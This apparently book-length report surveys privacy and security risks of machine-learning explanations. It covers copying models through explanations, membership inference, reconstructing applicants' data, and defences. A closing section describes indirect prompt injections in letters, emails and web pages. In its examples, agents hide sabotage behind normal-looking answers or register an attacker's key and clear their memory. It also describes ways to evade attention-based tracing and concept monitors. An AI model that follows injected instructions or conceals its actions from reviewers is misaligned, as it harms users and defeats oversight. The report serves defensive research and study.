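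The number of queries can understate how much information an attacker gets. A single SHAP or LIME explanation can take thousands of runs of the model, so an attacker who sends 100 requests may benefit from far more than 100 answers.

Magara and colleagues ran a controlled test of Autolycus, an earlier attack in which the attacker starts from a few known cases, requests LIME or SHAP explanations, and alters the features that the explanations rank highest. They replaced one component of the attack at a time and tested it on six tabular data sets, with five types of model for each.

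In general, using the ranking worked no better than choosing features at random. The average difference was −0.16 percentage points for SHAP and −0.64 for LIME, both well within the margin of error. The exceptions included a data set about mushrooms, where SHAP rankings improved copies of a decision tree by 9.8 points and of a random forest by 6.9, but made copies of a logistic regression 11.2 points worse.

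The range boundaries in LIME's explanations were more helpful. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal numbers of people in them, and its explanations include the boundaries, as in "debt above 3.5 counted against you". Using these boundaries to choose the next query improved agreement by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in the best case.

However, the edges describe the lender's past applicants, not its formula, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them independently. In the 12 combinations of data and model where the edges had clearly helped, Magara and colleagues found that edges from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's. For one set of crop data, a single example of each crop was enough.

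They then built Cutpurse, which never requests an explanation. It makes its own edges and searches for the boundary between cases that get different answers. On data with numerical features, its copies agreed with the original model 7.0 points more often than copies made by Autolycus with full explanations. When the service withheld the edges, the difference was 16.3 points.

Most of those gains come from a better search, so they do not measure leakage, but they do show how a defence can look better than it is. On the crop data, withholding the edges cut Autolycus's agreement with a logistic regression from 80.4% to 39.5%. A company that tested only this attack would conclude that withholding the edges works, but Cutpurse reached 91.6% agreement without them.

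The study has clear limits. The attacker received the model's probabilities for each answer, which are themselves informative, and knew what type of model to build. When the attacker's data covered only 6 of the 17 crops, or 4 of 10 handwritten digits in another data set, the service's edges beat the attacker's own in all eight tests, by 5.4 points on average. Cutpurse also did slightly worse than Autolycus on data made up of categories.

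Autolycus uses only the order of the features and ignores the size of the attributions. In the lender's case, the sizes reveal the formula, because LIME's weights of 2, −3 and 1 are its coefficients. Magara and colleagues showed that one popular way of using LIME and SHAP gives little extra help to an attacker with good data. Their result does not apply to gradients or counterfactuals.

### Defences that fail

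Companies often limit queries or look for suspicious patterns in them. Aïvodji and colleagues argue that these defenses are unlikely to stop copying through counterfactuals. Their attack needs few queries and doesn't adapt them to earlier answers, so the requests can look like those of ordinary users. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts.

This objection is stronger for an open online service than for a lender. Someone applying for credit normally has to prove who they are and can't freely choose their income and debt, so a lender that explains only real decisions is much harder to copy than the services in these experiments. A strict query limit can also help against better attacks. With only 100 queries, Cutpurse sometimes did worse than Autolycus because it used up to 55 of them on preparation.

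Watermarks are hidden patterns that a copied model inherits from the original, so the owner can recognise a copy that somebody offers to the public. They don't help against a competitor who runs the copy privately.

Slightly altering the explanations has done little to hinder copying. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, small deliberate changes shifted the accuracy of the copies by only 0.49 and 0.65 percentage points on two sets of images. An explanation can look different to a person and still contain most of the information that helps with copying.

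Stronger noise does protect the model, but it leaves the applicant worse off. In *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, to train software that generates counterfactuals. They tested it on a network that predicts whether house prices in an area are above the median.

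| | No noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of the copy after 50 queries | 70% | 50% |
| Agreement of the copy after 1,000 queries | 80% | 72% |
| Average rise in the model's probability for the desired result | 0.488 | 0.055 |

After 50 queries, the noise left the copy performing no better than guessing. After 1,000, the copy had regained much of its lost performance, but the explanations had become almost worthless. If a lender's model gave an applicant a 20% probability of repaying, an average counterfactual without noise would raise that to about 69%. With the most noise, it would raise it to about 26%, which would probably still mean a refusal. Such an explanation is inadequate because it no longer shows what would have led to approval.

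Adding the noise while training the model can make it less accurate. On a second data set, where the task is to detect from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open, the highest noise level reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%.

Differential privacy is also unsuited to preventing model copying, because it hides any single person's contribution to the training data, while a copier wants the general rule the model learned from everyone. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can still copy a model trained with it.

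### Copying as a check on the lender

Refused applicants can use the same methods to test whether the lender's explanations are true. Suppose the three applicants in the earlier table all live in the west of the city and compare their letters. They can work out that the lender approves anyone for whom 2·income − 3·debt + years is at least 0. An applicant from the east, with income 4, debt 3 and three years at the address, then shows them a refusal. Their copy of the model gives this applicant a score of 2, so it would have approved the application.

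Comparing the four letters shows that they can't all be complete explanations of the same rule, and none of the applicants could have discovered this alone. It doesn't prove that the lender uses postcodes, because the lender might have changed its model between the letters or used some other feature that they left out. The expert in CK's case wanted her to have other people's scores for much the same kind of check. Measures that prevent copying would also prevent such checks, so a dishonest lender has an additional reason to adopt them.

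## How explanations reveal personal data

When rejected loan applicants compare letters to check a lender's decisions, they reveal their finances to one another. The letters may also reveal information about earlier borrowers, because the lender trained its model on their data. Explanations can therefore expose both the person the decision is about and the people in the training data, and a defence that protects one may not protect the other.

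### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record and learns only that the developers used it, but that can be sensitive too. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends treatments for a particular disease. Anyone whose medical record helped to train it probably has the disease.

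These attacks work best on models that overfit, or do much better on their training data than on new cases. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so an overfitted model tends to be more certain about them. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that feature attributions can reveal this certainty.

Suppose the lender converts each score s into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). An applicant who scores 0 has a probability of 50% and a gradient of (0.50, −0.75, 0.25). The refused applicant, who scores −3, has a probability of about 5% and a gradient of roughly (0.09, −0.14, 0.05). The gradient shrinks as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. Shokri and colleagues measure the spread of the attributions by summing their squared differences from the mean, which gives 0.875 for the first applicant and 0.029 for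 the second. Their attack classifies an applicant as a "member" whenever the spread is below a threshold.

With the lender's short formula, a small spread shows only that an applicant is far from the cut-off. In a large network that has memorised its training data, it is also evidence that the person's record was in that data. The attack worked on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. The hospital model classified 98% of its training cases correctly but only 52% of new ones. On the Adult census data, where the model was 85% accurate on both training and new cases, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on images. An attacker who already knew how wrong the model's prediction was for each record gained nothing from the explanation.

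Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, instead use the distance between a refused applicant and their counterfactual to infer whether the lender trained on that applicant's data. Training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary, but so do applicants heavily in debt. In their better test, the attacker allows for this by training "shadow" models on similar data that leaves the person out. If the shadow models put the counterfactual about one unit away and the lender's model puts it two units away, the lender probably trained on that person. The attacker needs only one counterfactual per person, but must also have similar data and know how the lender trained its model.

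The results varied widely. Oksuz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.679 for the attack in one setting with home-equity loan data. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, it found 5.13% of members. In several settings with census and diabetes data, the attack's results were close to guessing.

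As with rare poisoned files, false alarms can outnumber correct matches. If this attack checked 1,000 members and 10,000 outsiders, it would flag about 51 members and 100 outsiders, so about two-thirds of its matches would be wrong.

### Why averages hide the risk

An attack can look harmless on average and still expose a few people. Suppose it identifies 10 out of 1,000 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 990 and for 1,000 outsiders. Its overall accuracy is only 50.25%. Researchers therefore increasingly report how many members an attack finds at a low rate of false alarms.

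Huang and colleagues tested image models that were first trained on a general collection of photographs and then fine-tuned on a smaller one. On one collection, a simple threshold on the spread of the attributions had an AUC of 0.559 and found 1.1% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. A version that used shadow models trained with and without each image raised the AUC only to 0.613, but it found 12% of members at the same false-alarm rate.

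Shokri and colleagues also found that explanations based on influence functions were especially likely to reveal data about minorities, because unusual training records tend to have more influence on predictions.

A failed attack is also only weak evidence that an explanation method is safe. Shokri and colleagues' attack on SmoothGrad's averaged gradients did no better than guessing which records were in the training data. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack that uses only the explanation. On small colour photographs explained with SmoothGrad, it found 10.4% of the training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, where guessing would find 0.1%. That attacker had some of the model's training data; with entirely separate data, the attack found 5.7%. An earlier version, trained in the conventional way, found 0.07%.

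### Counterfactuals that copy real people

Some explanation methods disclose training data much more directly. NICE, a method for generating counterfactuals, finds the most similar real person who received a different decision and copies that person's values into the applicant's file until the decision changes.

Suppose the refused applicant has income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address, and the closest approved borrower has income 4, debt 2.9 and five years. Replacing only the applicant's debt with the borrower's gives a score of 6 − 8.7 + 3 = 0.3, which is an approval. The lender therefore tells the applicant to reduce the debt to 2.9, which is exactly what that borrower owes. Another method, Dice-kdtree, returns a complete training record as the counterfactual.

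In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a collection of counterfactuals like synthetic data, which is artificial data that imitates real records. One of their tests counts how many counterfactuals lie close to a given record. An unusually high count suggests that the record, or one very like it, was in the training data.

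They report successful attacks of this kind with no access to the model. Limits on queries offer little protection, because an attacker can collect explanations that the lender gave to other people. A group of applicants could assemble the same collection to check the lender's honesty. Computing the counterfactual from the formula, which gives a debt of 3, would answer the applicant's question without copying anyone's record.

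### Reconstructing the applicant's own data

Model inversion is the reconstruction of private input or training data from what a model or explanation reveals. For the lender's formula, anyone who knows the weights and the reference can calculate an applicant's data from the Shapley values:

feature = average + Shapley value ÷ weight

| | Average | Shapley value | Weight | Reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
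| Income | 4 | −2 | 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Debt | 2 | −6 | −3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Years at address | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

The result is (3, 4, 3), the applicant's complete file. An attacker can find the weights and averages by applying for loans. Two applications with incomes of 5 and 7 would have Shapley values of 2 and 6 for income. Each extra unit of income adds 2 to the Shapley value, so the weight is 2 and the average is 4.

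The applicant already knows these figures, so the danger is that other people will see the explanation. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* describes two ways this could happen: a company might send explanations to an outside firm that checks its model for bias, or customers might post them on social media. Both may be less careful with Shapley values than with a bank statement. Some explanation software also prints the private features next to the Shapley values, so no attack is needed to learn them.

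The paper tests the attack on explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM, using four types of model and six real data sets. An attacker with similar data and 100 queries reconstructed features with an average error of 10%. An attacker with no such data could reconstruct at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. Important features were easier to recover. If the lender's formula gave years at the address a weight of 0, the Shapley value for that feature would always be 0 and would reveal nothing about how long the applicant had lived there.

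Random variation in sampled Shapley values makes the reconstruction less precise, but it hides a feature well only if the variation is large compared with the differences between people. The attack works even if the applicant's data was never in the training set.

Images can leak in the same way. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructs images from a model's prediction and a map of the regions that influenced it. The map preserves some of the image's layout, so the reconstructions were better than those made from predictions alone.

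### Inferring race or sex

A lender may leave race and sex out of its model, but an explanation based on other features could still reveal them. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, trained a second model to guess these attributes from explanations, using four data sets and four explanation methods. The table shows average F1 scores (the maximum is 1). The scores for predictions are averages of results they quote from an earlier study.

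| What the attacker sees | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, attribute withheld from the model | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Predictions, attribute withheld | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Explanations, attribute included | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Predictions, attribute included | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that withholding the attribute does not protect it and that explanations reveal more than predictions. Their figures support the second claim only when the model uses the attribute. When it doesn't, explanations give the attacker no clear advantage over predictions.

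The scores also overstate how well the attack works. About two-thirds of people in the Adult census data are men, so guessing "man" for everyone would score 0.80. With sex withheld, the attack scored 0.82–0.85 on that data, so the explanations revealed only a little about a person's sex.

In the tests with the attribute withheld, the attacker could also choose the input. Someone who already knows an applicant's income, debt and address can guess race or sex from those without the explanation. The explanation is more dangerous when an attacker has stolen it but doesn't have the applicant's data.

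### What differential privacy guarantees

The limit that differential privacy puts on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Suppose two data sets differ in one person's record, and M is a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Here D and D′ are the two data sets in either order, a smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

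The definition of differential privacy limits membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data as members, it can correctly flag at most about e^ε times that percentage of actual members, which is 2.7% when ε = 1.

An explanation computed only from a differentially private model has the same privacy guarantee as the model. An attacker with the model could calculate anything the explanation reveals about the training data, and differential privacy already limits what any such calculation can reveal. The guarantee does not cover explanation methods that use the training data again, such as NICE and Dice-kdtree, so developers must protect that second use separately.

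The guarantee covers only the training data, so it doesn't protect the applicant, whose file is an input. Suppose private training changes the lender's weights to 2.1, −2.9 and 0.9. The Shapley values for the refused applicant become −2.1, −5.8 and 0. Dividing them by the new weights and adding the averages still gives exactly (3, 4, 3).

A similar guarantee for the applicant would be of little use, because the explanation would have to stay almost the same whatever the applicant's income and debt were. It could therefore give very little information about why this applicant was refused.

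### What the defences cost

In *Explanations Leak* (February 2026), Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues tested differentially private training on models that return NICE counterfactuals. One model used brain signals to detect whether someone's eyes were open, the same task as in the earlier copying experiment, and the other used Wi-Fi signals to identify which building someone was in. The second column of the table below follows from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring δ, and the rest are their results.

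| ε | Most members an attack could find at 1% false alarms | Accuracy, brain signals | Accuracy, location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 82% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 81% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 90% | 86% |
| No differential privacy | 100% | 96% | 100% |

At ε = 5 or more, the mathematical guarantee rules out very little, although real attacks usually achieve much less than it allows. The guarantee also covers only the models, not NICE's explanations, because NICE uses the training data directly.

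Without differential privacy, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on the brain-signal data from 58% to 77%. With differential privacy at ε = 3, they raised it from 27% to 79%. The 27% figure is suspicious, because an attacker who is right that rarely on a yes-or-no question could do better by reversing every answer. It probably makes private training look more effective, and counterfactuals more harmful, than they were.

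In another test, at ε = 10, the attack missed 56% of the training records without counterfactuals and 9% with them. This measure ignores false alarms, so an attack that labeled every record as training data would miss none.

Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private training hardly affected how close the counterfactuals were to the original inputs. But close counterfactuals are little help when the model is wrong, and at ε = 1 the location model was wrong in 60% of cases. The researchers kept its accuracy at 100% by instead training it on only the most informative 10% of the available records. This protected the other 90% from membership inference, but not the selected records.

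Private training can reduce accuracy less when a model needs to learn less from the private data. Huang and colleagues used it only for fine-tuning and report that the models stayed accurate while most attacks did about as well as guessing. Some attacks still had slight success at ε = 8.

DeepLeak changes the explanations instead of the model. For some explanation methods, it searches for settings that leak less. For others, it limits extreme attributions, sets weak ones to zero and adds noise. Ben Hmida and colleagues report 46.5–95% less leakage, with an average loss of at most 3.3% in the explanations' usefulness. The table shows the percentage of members their attack identified in one set of photographs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

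| Explanation method | No defence | DeepLeak | Private training (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| SHAP | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIME | 10.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ProtoDash | 14.9 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Anchors | 45.4 | 14.2 | 41.8 |

ProtoDash explains a decision by showing representative examples from a data set. Private training barely reduced its leakage here, as one would expect if the method uses the original data. Anchors, which lists conditions that are enough to keep a prediction the same, remained leaky under both defences.

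The 3.3% figure is an average, and some losses were 7–8%. It also measures only stability under small changes to the input, not faithfulness. Noppel criticised other evaluations for the same weakness. DeepLeak chooses its settings by testing them against one attack and offers no formal guarantee, so a stronger attack might recover some of the lost information.

Protecting only the predictions doesn't work either. MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidence scores to disrupt membership inference, but in tests cited by Oksuz and colleagues, attacks that used explanations still had AUCs of 0.872–0.885.

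The best way to protect the person whose decision is explained is often to keep the explanation as confidential as their file. The lender can restrict and log access to stored reports, and encrypt and delete them as it does other personal records. It can also give less precise numbers. If it rounds Shapley values to the nearest 5, the applicant sees 0 for income, −5 for debt and 0 for years at the address. A thief can then work out only that income is between 2.75 and 5.25 and debt between 2.83 and 4.5. The applicant can still see that debt mattered most, but not that a low income also counted.

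### Do more faithful explanations always leak more?

An explanation that is closer to the model's real workings seems likely to give away more. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe earlier work suggesting that more accurate explanation methods may carry a higher risk to members of the training set. Some evidence supports the general idea. Exact Shapley values for a linear model let an attacker reconstruct the input exactly, while noisy ones allow only an estimate. Shokri and colleagues thought that methods such as SmoothGrad leaked less partly because they test the model on unrealistic inputs, which can make the explanations worse.

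But the loan example contradicts the general claim. The gradient (2, −3, 1) and the Shapley values (−2, −6, 0) are both completely faithful to the lender's formula. The gradient is the same for every applicant, so it reveals nothing about this one, while the Shapley values reveal the applicant's whole file. The gradient is the greater risk to the model's secrecy, however.

Less faithful explanations can also leak more. Guided backpropagation doesn't measure the network's sensitivity, yet in DeepLeak's tests it exposed about twice as many members as the size of the gradient did. On a second set of photographs, guided backpropagation exposed 45.3% of members and the size of the gradient exposed 18.8%. Oksuz and colleagues also cite a study in which simple models built to approximate a complex model could reveal more about membership than the complex model itself.

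Leakage depends on whether the explanation preserves the particular information an attacker needs, so a lender can often reduce it without making its explanations less faithful. For example, "With debt at 3, we would have approved you" is exactly true of the formula and doesn't copy anyone's record. It also doesn't state the applicant's income or current debt, although someone who knew the formula could still work out that 2·income plus years at the address equals 9.

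## Language models: stated reasons, reasoning text and tampered instructions

A scoring model needs separate software to explain its output, but anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get an answer in ordinary sentences. The same model generates that answer, so whoever controls the model's input can influence both the decision and the explanation.

A language model's context is all the text it processes before it answers. It usually starts with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and any documents or tool results. All of this reaches the model as one stream of text, and the model can follow text that was supplied only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding an instruction in a document, web page or email.

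Suppose the lender's assistant reads each applicant's file and writes a recommendation. The refused applicant uploads an employer's letter containing a line that human readers can't see. The line tells the assistant to recommend approval and give the applicant's steady job as the reason. If the assistant does so, an investigator can look for an explanation in four places.

| Source | Effect of the hidden line | Effect of an altered system prompt |
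|---|---|---|
| The reason the model states | The attacker can dictate it | Whoever altered the prompt can dictate it |
| The reasoning text it writes before answering | May mention the line or leave it out | May mention the change or leave it out |
| Tracing the output to parts of the context | Can point to the letter | Can point to the prompt, but not to who changed it |
| Analysis of the model's internals | May show the line's influence, unless its wording distorts the readings | May show which topics the prompt brought up, but not who changed it |

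### Answers that hide the attack

A competent attacker will want the assistant's answer to look normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether attackers could achieve this. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction in a marketing email made the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw only an ordinary list of emails.

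The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so every model tested could give a reassuring account of a task it had just sabotaged. Participants could see the conversation in advance and try repeatedly, so the rates don't show how often such attacks succeed in everyday use.

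A stated reason can be true and still not explain the output. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini review a research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The review strongly recommended acceptance, citing the paper's theoretical contributions and key findings. The paper may have had those strengths, so comparing the review with the paper would not necessarily show that the instruction had influenced the review.

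Asking a model to cite its sources doesn't reliably help either. Wang and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to cite the passages behind its answers. Only 21–25% of the passages it cited were malicious when attackers had injected instructions, compared with 61–74% when they had planted false facts. One possible reason is that a false fact looks like support for an answer, whereas an instruction doesn't. A larger model might do better, but attackers can also inject instructions about what to cite.

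### The change to Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that it was adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. When people asked why, Grok gave several different explanations.

| Date | Grok's explanation |
|---|---|
| 14 May | It "appears" that someone instructed it to address the topic, probably in line with Musk's influence |
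| Reported on 15 May | Its creators at xAI instructed it |
| Morning of 15 May | Nobody had programmed it to promote such ideas |
| After xAI's public statement | A "rogue employee" had changed its prompts |

The first and third come from a CNBC report, NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025), and the second comes from Nolan and Smith's *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (2025).

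The first explanation was partly right, but it is weak evidence that Grok could observe the cause of its own behaviour. In the replies CNBC saw, Grok cited X posts and press reports about its strange answers, and concluded that the circumstances suggested a deliberate change to its "programming or training data". Anyone reading the same posts and reports could have guessed the same. The last explanation closely resembled one that xAI had already published.

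According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic and circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not disclose who made the change, what the new wording was or how it got past the reviewers.

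If xAI's account is correct, the cause was outside the model. The system prompt is part of the input, so the same model can behave differently when someone edits it. An investigator who examined only the model's weights might find nothing wrong, just as the lender's formula still works correctly when an intruder changes an applicant's debt. Tracing Grok's output could have led to a line in the prompt, but only xAI's records of edits and logins could show who added it.

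xAI's explanation is more informative than Grok's, but the public still can't verify most of it. The behavior started suddenly, which fits an edited prompt, and xAI had access to evidence that outsiders lacked. But xAI was investigating itself, and outsiders are least able to check its claim that the edit was unauthorized. Publishing the prompts helps only if the bot receives the same text.

Grok posted antisemitic and other extremist content after an update in July 2025. xAI blamed a change "independent of the underlying language model", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company said an outdated instruction had slipped into the system prompt, The Decoder reports in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The instruction told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, and Grok echoed extremist posts.

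The prompt may explain why the posts began when they did, but it doesn't fully explain why an instruction to be politically incorrect produced praise for extremism. Another model might have responded differently to the same words. That question also concerns Grok's training, and xAI has disclosed little about it, according to The Decoder.

### How faithful is the reasoning text?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a better record of how the model reached its answer than a reason written afterwards, because it can influence the answer. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, that part of the text probably mattered little. Researchers also add hints to questions and check whether the reasoning acknowledges them.

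*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of openly available models, describes mixed results from earlier work. One study found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning, but it used only hints that push a model to agree with the user. Another tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

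If those rates hold whenever a hint has changed the answer, a harmful hint that did so would go unmentioned in the reasoning only 5.4% of the time. An investigator who found no mention of one would therefore have good evidence that no harmful hint had changed the answer. A helpful hint would go unmentioned at least 98% of the time, so finding no mention of one would give the investigator almost no evidence about whether one had changed the answer.

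The second figure may understate how faithful the model was. If DeepSeek-R1 could solve a puzzle unaided, it may not have used the hint, in which case it had nothing to acknowledge. But the difference matters for security, because attackers choose how to word their instructions. An instruction that reads like useful background for the task might be less likely to appear in the reasoning than an obvious command.

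An investigator can therefore use reasoning text to find leads. If the lending assistant's reasoning quotes the line in the employer's letter, the investigator knows where to look. But the line may still have decided the outcome even if the reasoning mentions only the applicant's steady job.

### Tracing an output to a passage

Context tracing treats each passage in the context as a feature and calculates how much that passage contributed to the output, so it doesn't depend on the model's own account. The simplest approach is to remove one passage and see whether the output changes. If the assistant recommends approval with the employer's letter and refusal without it, the letter changed the recommendation.

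This fails if the attacker has hidden the same instruction in two documents, because removing either document leaves the other copy in place. Testing each document alone solves that problem but misses an instruction split between two documents. In the table below, a contribution of 1 means a passage makes the difference between refusal and approval.

| Method | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
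|---|---|---|
| Remove one document | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| Test one document alone | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |

Shapley values cover both cases, but they require many runs of a large model. In tests with contexts of about 11,000 words, Wang and colleagues needed 456 seconds to estimate them for one answer. The estimates were also noisy, and only 68% of the passages they identified were malicious. *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier tracing method, reached 94% but took 404 seconds.

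AttnTrace takes about 22 seconds because it uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. As the model generates each word, these weights determine how much information it takes from each earlier piece of text. A few pieces, such as full stops, often receive most of the weight in a passage, so AttnTrace scores each passage using only its five highest weights.

Repeated instructions are also harder to distinguish from harmless text, because the copies split the model's attention. The weights add up to 1, so if m pieces of text look identical to the model, each can receive at most 1/m. With five copies of an instruction, the limit for each is 0.2. AttnTrace repeatedly draws a random 40% of the passages and recalculates the weights. A sample contains two of the five copies on average, which raises the limit to 0.5 and makes the copies easier to detect.

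In the 11,000-word test, with the instruction injected five times, 99% of the passages AttnTrace identified were malicious, and it found 81% of all malicious passages. It could identify only five passages per answer, but there were about six malicious ones because some instructions ran across two passages. In another test, removing the passages it identified cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

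AttnTrace can also trace the output of models whose internals are secret, by running the same text through Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the passages it identified this way reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 60% to zero. This is direct evidence that those passages mattered to GPT-5, even though the attention weights came from a different model, which would normally cast doubt on the explanation. In the peer-review example, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to find the hidden instruction in an 18,350-word paper. Another review without the instruction would be needed to tell whether the paper would have received a good review anyway.

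### Attackers who expect tracing

Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace against attacks designed to evade it. They optimised malicious text to produce the attacker's chosen answer while drawing as little of the model's attention as possible. The attacks still produced that answer 94–98% of the time, but AttnTrace identified the malicious text every time. The researchers found it difficult to write text that controlled the answer without drawing the model's attention.

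Splitting an instruction into four parts and scattering them worked better for the attacker. When AttnTrace flagged five passages, 78–84% of them were malicious, and it found 77–87% of all the parts. Flagging ten passages raised the share found to 88–98%, but more than half of the flagged passages were harmless. That error rate may be acceptable if a person reviews the results, but not if software automatically deletes every flagged passage or treats it as malicious.

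Results also depend on which evasive attack the researchers try. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tracing method for systems that retrieve documents, and reports accuracy of 99–100% against an adaptive injection attack. But Wang and colleagues found that RAGOrigin performs poorly against split instructions because it measures each passage's contribution independently, which fails in cases like the two-document example.

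### Tracing an agent's actions

An agent may take many legitimate steps between reading a malicious instruction and causing visible harm. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to download software and upload it to a code repository. The download page contains a hidden instruction. While completing the user's task, the agent also registers an attacker's access key and then clears its working memory. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the key before the attacker uses it.

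AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and works backwards:

1. It finds the user's request that preceded the action.
2. It uses the agent's reasoning text to work out which earlier result led to each step, and checks these links against the actions the agent actually took.
3. It marks steps that go beyond what the request reasonably authorised.
4. It follows the marked steps back to their origin. If they begin with outside content, it reports that content as the injection. Otherwise it allows that the agent may simply have made a mistake.

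AgentTracer identified the exact entry point 94% of the time on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary actions. In a smaller comparison, it again reached 94%, while the general-purpose agent Codex reached 70% when asked to investigate the logs directly.

AgentTracer relies on logs and a record of the agent's reasoning, and an attack could compromise both. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the logs. When they replaced the links drawn from the reasoning with a simple sequence of actions, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. The attacks in their tests came from existing collections and were not designed to deceive AgentTracer. AgentTracer uses a language model to read logs that contain the attacker's text, so an attacker might try to manipulate the investigation as well.

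Other software tries to stop the harmful action before it happens. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttnLocate, which uses patterns in attention weights to find the words guiding an agent's next action. It then checks whether the source of those words has the authority to request that action. The same sentence can be legitimate in a user's request and unauthorised in a web page, so this check is more useful than looking for suspicious wording.

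AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If one action in 1,000 came from an injection, AttnLocate would raise about 67 false alarms for each injected action. It also requires access to the model's attention weights, so a lender that rents a closed model can't run it without the developer's help.

### Reading concepts inside the model

Some researchers look for recognisable concepts in a model's internal activity. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature for "following an instruction" became active while the lending assistant read the employer's letter, an investigator would have reason to examine the letter.

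*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether these readings survive small, deliberate changes to the input, and found them consistently vulnerable across several open models, autoencoders and data sets. The paper warns that attackers could use this weakness to hide harmful or deceptive outputs from people who monitor the readings, and suggests that related tools may have the same weakness.

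AttnTrace also uses information from inside a model, yet it withstood the attack on the model's attention weights. A plausible reason is that the model uses those weights to produce its answer, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the attack. The model doesn't use the autoencoder, so an attacker may be able to change the autoencoder's reading without losing control of the output, much as a small change to an image can alter its explanation but not its classification.

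Concept readings can still be useful, because an investigator can rerun the model on reworded versions of a passage and see whether the same concepts appear. But a single reading of text that an attacker wrote should not count as proof that the model was or wasn't following a hidden instruction.

### Private data in the reasoning

Reasoning text can reveal information that the model keeps out of its final answer. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) gives the example of a model that may tell a campfire story only if the user supplies a password, and must never reveal the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never leaked confidential information in its answers, but often leaked it in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returned to the user.

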